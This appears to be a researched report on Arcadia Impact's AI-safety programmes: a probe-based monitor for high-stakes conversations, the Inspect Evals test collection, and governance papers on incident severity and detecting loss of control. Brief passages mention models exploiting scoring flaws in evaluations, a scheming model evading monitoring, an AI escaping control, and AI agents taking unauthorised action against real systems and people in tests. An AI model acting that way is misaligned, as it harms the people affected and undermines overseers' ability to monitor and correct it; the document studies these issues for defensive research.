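A later LASR Labs team cited the absorption paper among its reasons for preferring probes to SAEs in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025). LASR Labs funded the four first authors. The paper dates from June 2025, the month after the spring cohort ended, so it probably came from that cohort.

The team wanted to detect conversations in which a language model's output could have serious consequences, such as when a chatbot gives medical or investment advice. A company could have a second language model read every conversation, but this is expensive. A probe needs about a millionth of the computation because it reuses activations the first model has already computed, but the company must have access to that model's internals.

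McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write examples of high-stakes and low-stakes messages, and trained probes to tell the two apart using Llama-3.3-70B's activations. They tested the probes on six datasets from other sources, including medical conversations and requests that involve software tools. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, about the same as that of monitors based on language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random high-stakes case a higher score than a random low-stakes one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

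The probes did less well when false alarms had to be rare. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes cases, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. If 1,000 of 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 430 of them and wrongly flag 990 low-stakes ones. That would be a poor basis for blocking users, as the team acknowledged, but it could be acceptable if a flag only triggers a closer look.

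They therefore tested a two-stage system. The probe scores every conversation, then a language model scores only the ones the probe is least certain about, and the system averages the two scores for those. One monitor with 8 billion parameters did as well scoring 40% of the conversations in this system as it did scoring all of them without the probe. The two-stage system performed almost as well as the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, with a fraction of the computation.

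Training a probe on 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would be used improved it considerably, and with more examples it outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. This comparison gives the probe an advantage, because the fine-tuned language-model monitors did not get the same extra training.

The test data were also easier than real conversations, because the team discarded the examples that GPT-4o found ambiguous. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test examples. People who checked a sample mostly agreed with its labels, but a probe could still have learned to reproduce GPT-4o's high-stakes labels, including the mistaken ones. Single words could also mislead the probe. It flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not after the team deleted "emergency". The probe detects only that a situation is serious. The team left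 it to future work to find out whether a similar probe could detect a model that is scheming against its users.

McKenzie and colleagues noted that Hoagy Cunningham and others, in work Anthropic published the same year, had also reused a model's activations for a first stage of monitoring that takes little compute. That work dealt with harmful requests and attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and many of its findings agreed with the LASR Labs team's. The agreement makes the result more credible, but it also suggests that the field would soon have had the basic idea without LASR Labs. The LASR Labs team added a public dataset, open code and a careful comparison with other monitors.

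## Inspect Evals and the AI Governance Taskforce: remote projects for experienced professionals

LASR Labs requires three months of full-time work in London, which many people with established careers can't do. Arcadia therefore also built the AI Safety Engineering Taskforce (ASET) and the AI Governance Taskforce, which these professionals could join remotely and part-time. ASET's engineers worked on evaluations, which are standard tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves.

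### How ASET built Inspect Evals

ASET's main project was Inspect Evals, a free collection of ready-made evaluations. They run on Inspect, software that UK AISI wrote and released in May 2024. Researchers use Inspect to give a model a task, score the result and keep a record, and Inspect Evals supplies the tasks. Different teams run the two projects, as Jay Bailey, the technical lead of Inspect Evals, explained in a forum comment.

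UK AISI, Arcadia and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, launched the Inspect Evals collection in November 2024. Until then, many organisations had written their own versions of published tests, according to Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals*. They duplicated each other's work, and few outsiders reviewed it. The collection let researchers run even complicated tests with a single command. UK AISI has paid for its management since January 2025, at first through a contract with ASET. The collection grew from more than 70 evaluations in mid-2025 to more than 90 that September. It now has over 200, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*.

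To keep up with new tests, ASET organised volunteers into five-week cohorts, with one project manager for every five to ten engineers. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe the process in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*. After a week of onboarding, each volunteer wrote a plan covering the test's scope, its scoring and how to check the results. The manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan before any coding began. Volunteers then checked each other's code in pairs. Reviewers also read the logs to check whether a broken tool had made a model fail or a loophole had let it pass.

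Finally, they ran a leading model on the test and compared its score with the original result. They had to investigate any difference of more than 5%. Such differences were fairly common because researchers often leave out details like the model's exact settings.

Running a whole test can be expensive, so volunteers often used a random subset that cost at most $100 or covered 10–20% of the questions. The 5% check is weak on a small subset because correct code can fail it and faulty code can pass by chance. If a model's true score is 70%, correct code run on 50 random questions will give a score that is off by more than five percentage points about four times in ten.

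Chance affects comparisons between models too. Suppose that models A and B answer the same 400 questions, and A gets 70% right and B 64%. The simplest method treats the two scores as independent. The standard error of the 6-point gap, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance, is then

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 400 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 400) ≈ 0.033

The 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 6 ± 6.5 points. It includes zero, so the models might be equally good.

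But the scores are not independent, because both models tend to fail on the hard questions. A paired comparison takes this into account by looking at the difference between the models on each question. Suppose that only A is right on 9% of the questions, only B is right on 3%, and the models do equally well on the rest. The standard error falls to

√((0.09 + 0.03 − 0.06²) / 400) ≈ 0.017

The interval is now 6 ± 3.3 points, which excludes zero, so the same answers are good evidence that A is better. Abbas and colleagues recommended paired comparisons for this reason, and warned that showing only average scores on leaderboards can make noise look like a real difference.

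### Users, complaints and a funding gap

In autumn 2025 Arcadia Impact sought funding for Inspect Evals on Manifund and published statements from its users. Joe Skinner of UK AISI called the collection core to his research. His colleague Michael Schmatz wrote that CAISI, the US government's counterpart to UK AISI, had based its version of a hacking test called Cybench on the one in Inspect Evals. Arcadia had asked for these statements, and most came from staff at UK AISI, which was already funding the project. But Schmatz's statement is stronger evidence than praise because it describes a specific use by another government.

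The collection also has users outside AI safety. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), a paper about a language model for military tasks, used it to test the model's general abilities. Abbas and colleagues had acknowledged that evaluation tools could also help people improve harmful capabilities.

Arcadia's appeal described complaints from six staff at UK AISI and two at CAISI, who had sent detailed feedback that September. Users did not always trust the evaluations, so they repeated the checks themselves and lost some of the time that a shared collection should save. Some evaluations crashed, and others failed unnoticed, for example when a model gained points by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. An update to Hugging Face software had stopped some from working. Many of these problems began in the original research code, which was not written for high-stakes uses such as testing a model before its release.

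Fixing them would take more staff, but ASET was about to have fewer. It had asked UK AISI to pay for the equivalent of 3.0 full-time staff, up from 1.5. The contract for September to November 2025 was expected to bring in £53,000, including VAT, which would cover only 1.2. ASET would then have about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to meet its targets for answering bug reports and reviewing code.

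Private donors gave Arcadia the full $50,000 it sought to pay the larger team of about three full-time staff for three months. The money helped maintain a tool that two governments used to test AI models. Neel Nanda gave the last $20,000 and Marius Hobbhahn gave $10,000, both from budgets that Manifund lets them distribute. Both thought a larger funder should support the project in the long run.

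### The move to Generality Labs

Arcadia no longer maintains Inspect Evals. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), released on 25 September, names the maintainer as Generality Labs, a London non-profit that builds tools for evaluating the risks of advanced AI. It mentions Arcadia only as an original contributor. Bailey's forum comment, which was online by 30 April 2026, still described Arcadia as running the project under contract to UK AISI and mentioned a restructuring whose outcome was uncertain. The handover therefore took place between his comment and the September release.

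Generality Labs may be ASET under a new name, since the timing of the restructuring roughly fits. But the release does not call it ASET's successor or explain the change, so a separate organisation could have taken over the work.

Contributors now need prior approval to propose code, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). Anyone else can report a problem, or publish an evaluation elsewhere and list it in a register. This may improve quality, but it makes it harder for newcomers to enter the field through the project. Matt Fisher, an engineer in Melbourne with 20 years' experience, began as an ASET volunteer in July 2024 and was its main senior engineer by January 2025.

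Arcadia still works with UK AISI. In *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team*, Draganov and Robertson describe a team of eight at Arcadia that does alignment research in close contact with the institute's alignment team. This work grew out of the earlier collaboration through LASR Labs and ASET, and Arcadia now does its own research as well as field-building.

### How the AI Governance Taskforce works

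The AI Governance Taskforce is for mid-career and senior professionals who want to move into AI governance. Participants work remotely, without pay, for about eight hours a week over 12 weeks. Each small team has a research lead and guidance from an outside expert. Arcadia Impact offered five projects for the cohort that began in late January 2026 (Arcadia Impact, 2026) and six for the next cohort, which ran from 1 June to 21 August.

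| Cohort | Project | Outside expert |
|---|---|---|
| Winter | Phases in the emergence of AI incidents | Sean McGregor, AI Incident Database |
| Winter | Public information as a way to detect loss of control over AI | Tommy Shaffer Shane, Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
| Winter | Stress-testing a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) | Henry Papadatos, SaferAI |
| Winter | Red lines for dangerous capabilities, through the network of AI safety institutes | Su Cizem, The Future Society |
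| Winter | A severity threshold for international incident response | Caio Machado, The Future Society |
| Summer | AI risk scenarios for governments | Elizabeth Dearden-Williams, UK AISI |
| Summer | How companies can manage knowledge of AI incidents under legal constraints | Sean McGregor, AI Incident Database |
| Summer | Red lines in the laws of middle powers | Caio Machado, The Future Society |
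| Summer | A weak international treaty or none | José Villalobos, Future of Life Institute |
| Summer | Testing AI agents in military command and control | Heather Frase, Virginia Tech |
| Summer | Shared understanding as a product of safety reviews | Robin Bloomfield, City University |

Each participant has about 96 hours for the project. A team of five has about 480 hours, or 12 weeks of full-time work for one person, which is a quarter of what a LASR Labs team of four can put into a paper. Even so, at least five of the eleven projects appear to have led to public papers: those on incident phases, loss of control, the severity threshold, government scenarios and middle powers. The summer cohort finished only in August, so more papers may follow.

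Students interested in AI governance have a separate programme, the Orion AI Governance Initiative. It supports them at the start of their careers through a policy accelerator, a mentorship programme and an internship.

### Counting AI incidents and judging their severity

Two papers co-authored by McGregor fit the project on incident phases. Neither states its cohort, and one uses data collected in October 2025, so it may have begun in an earlier round. Both address the difficulty of interpreting a rising count in AI incident databases, which rely mostly on news reports. The rise could mean that AI is becoming more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that journalists are paying more attention.

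*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates harm and exposure separately, where exposure means the opportunities for harm to occur. For example, if harm doubles while use triples, harm per use falls by a third. This trend counts as "mitigating", because existing safeguards may be working. If exposure and harm per use both rise, the trend is "escalating" and needs urgent attention.

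Their main example shows how misleading a raw count can be. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They counted 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all the increase almost certainly came from three broad entries, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users. The other nine matching entries for 2025 were individual cases and safety tests.

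In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) define six phases modelled on the course of an epidemic, from no known cases to rare and under control. They tested the idea on self-driving cars because California requires companies to report collisions, which gave them reliable figures to compare with the news. Statistical models could not determine the phase well enough on their own, so the researchers concluded that a panel of experts should decide, using the models as evidence.

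For the severity-threshold project, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. The criteria, set out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, include whether AI caused the event, how severe the harm was and whether containing it would require several countries to act. When the researchers applied them to ten incidents, five warranted international coordination, two a lower-level alert and three no international response.

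The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. They were harder to apply to harm that builds up from many small cases. The chatbot Grok, for example, produced about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour at its peak. A single image might not count as severe, so the team grouped incidents with the same root cause and judged them together. Gomez and colleagues point out that California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has no provision for such grouping.

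The Grok case also exposes a weakness in the criteria. Escalation required a severity of at least 4 out of 5, and the paper reports that the case met this threshold once the team had grouped the incidents. But it also reports that the case did not reach level 4 on the numerical scale in any single category of harm, so the decision to escalate seems to have depended partly on the team's own judgement. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that their scale cannot combine harms from different categories.

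Other harms are continuous, with no single event to report. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. An alarm triggered by any such harm would sound constantly. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying financial firms, which monitor fraud against a baseline and act when losses exceed a set tolerance.

### Advice for governments

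The most capable AI models come mainly from the United States and China, so other countries have to regulate models built elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) recorded whether the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions had provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen covered at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU had a binding requirement for developers to evaluate their models.

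This detail is useful because an ordinary list of AI policies would make these countries look better protected than they are, but it doesn't show what they should do next. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close some gaps without waiting for an international agreement. Anton Leicht, a policy writer they discuss, thinks such countries have little power over the companies that build AI and so should concentrate on how people use it. Most of the duties that Schwab and colleagues found apply to how AI is used.

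The government-scenarios project began from the premise that an AI crisis is hard to predict. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, give the example of pandemic influenza, which topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. The paper therefore proposes asking what a government would need to be able to do across many different crises.

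The team listed 65 such capabilities but rated only 13, each at most twice. They blamed the small number on a shortage of working hours, which is likely to be a common problem when volunteers have eight hours a week for an ambitious project. International joint action and the mobilisation of institutions came near the top under most of the prioritisation methods they tried, although they put little weight on the exact ranking.

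In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked whether outsiders could detect an AI system that had escaped human control. After 14 interviews with experts, they concluded that public information could help but could not reliably reveal such a system in real time. Their suggestions include studying conversations that users post online and watching for unexpected connections between computers.

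They also recommend monitoring traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. They write that outsiders could do this without privileged access, but also that the cloud companies are the ones that can see the traffic. The method would probably depend on those companies sharing data, which the paper also calls for.

When the paper came out in June 2026, there were no confirmed cases of loss of control to test its methods on. The following month, as Schwab and colleagues note, UK AISI and two AI developers described AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. Researchers could use these cases for a first check of which proposed signs an outsider would have seen.

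The Taskforce's earlier work with Good Ancestors, an Australian policy organisation, gave more direct political advice. Good Ancestors' *AI Governance Summer Fellowship* describes two papers by seven fellows from 2024–25. One argues that Pacific Island nations are vulnerable to AI but could influence global rules by voting together at the United Nations, building on their climate advocacy. The other proposes an Australian AI safety institute that could later help the wider region. The Pacific plan has a precedent, but UN votes often create expectations rather than binding rules, and the countries with the leading AI companies could ignore them.

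There is little evidence that policymakers have used any of this work. Good Ancestors doesn't mention policymakers using its two papers, and the others appeared only in 2026. The government-scenarios project has the closest connection to policymakers, since its outside expert worked at UK AISI. Her involvement suggests that someone in government thought the question worth studying, but it doesn't show that the institute adopted the project's findings.

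The papers are better evidence that some participants stay involved. Mengesha, Collins and Schwab each worked on an incident paper and then on a summer paper, and Mengesha and Schwab led the summer papers. Because the Taskforce is unpaid, their return shows continued interest in AI governance rather than a change of job.
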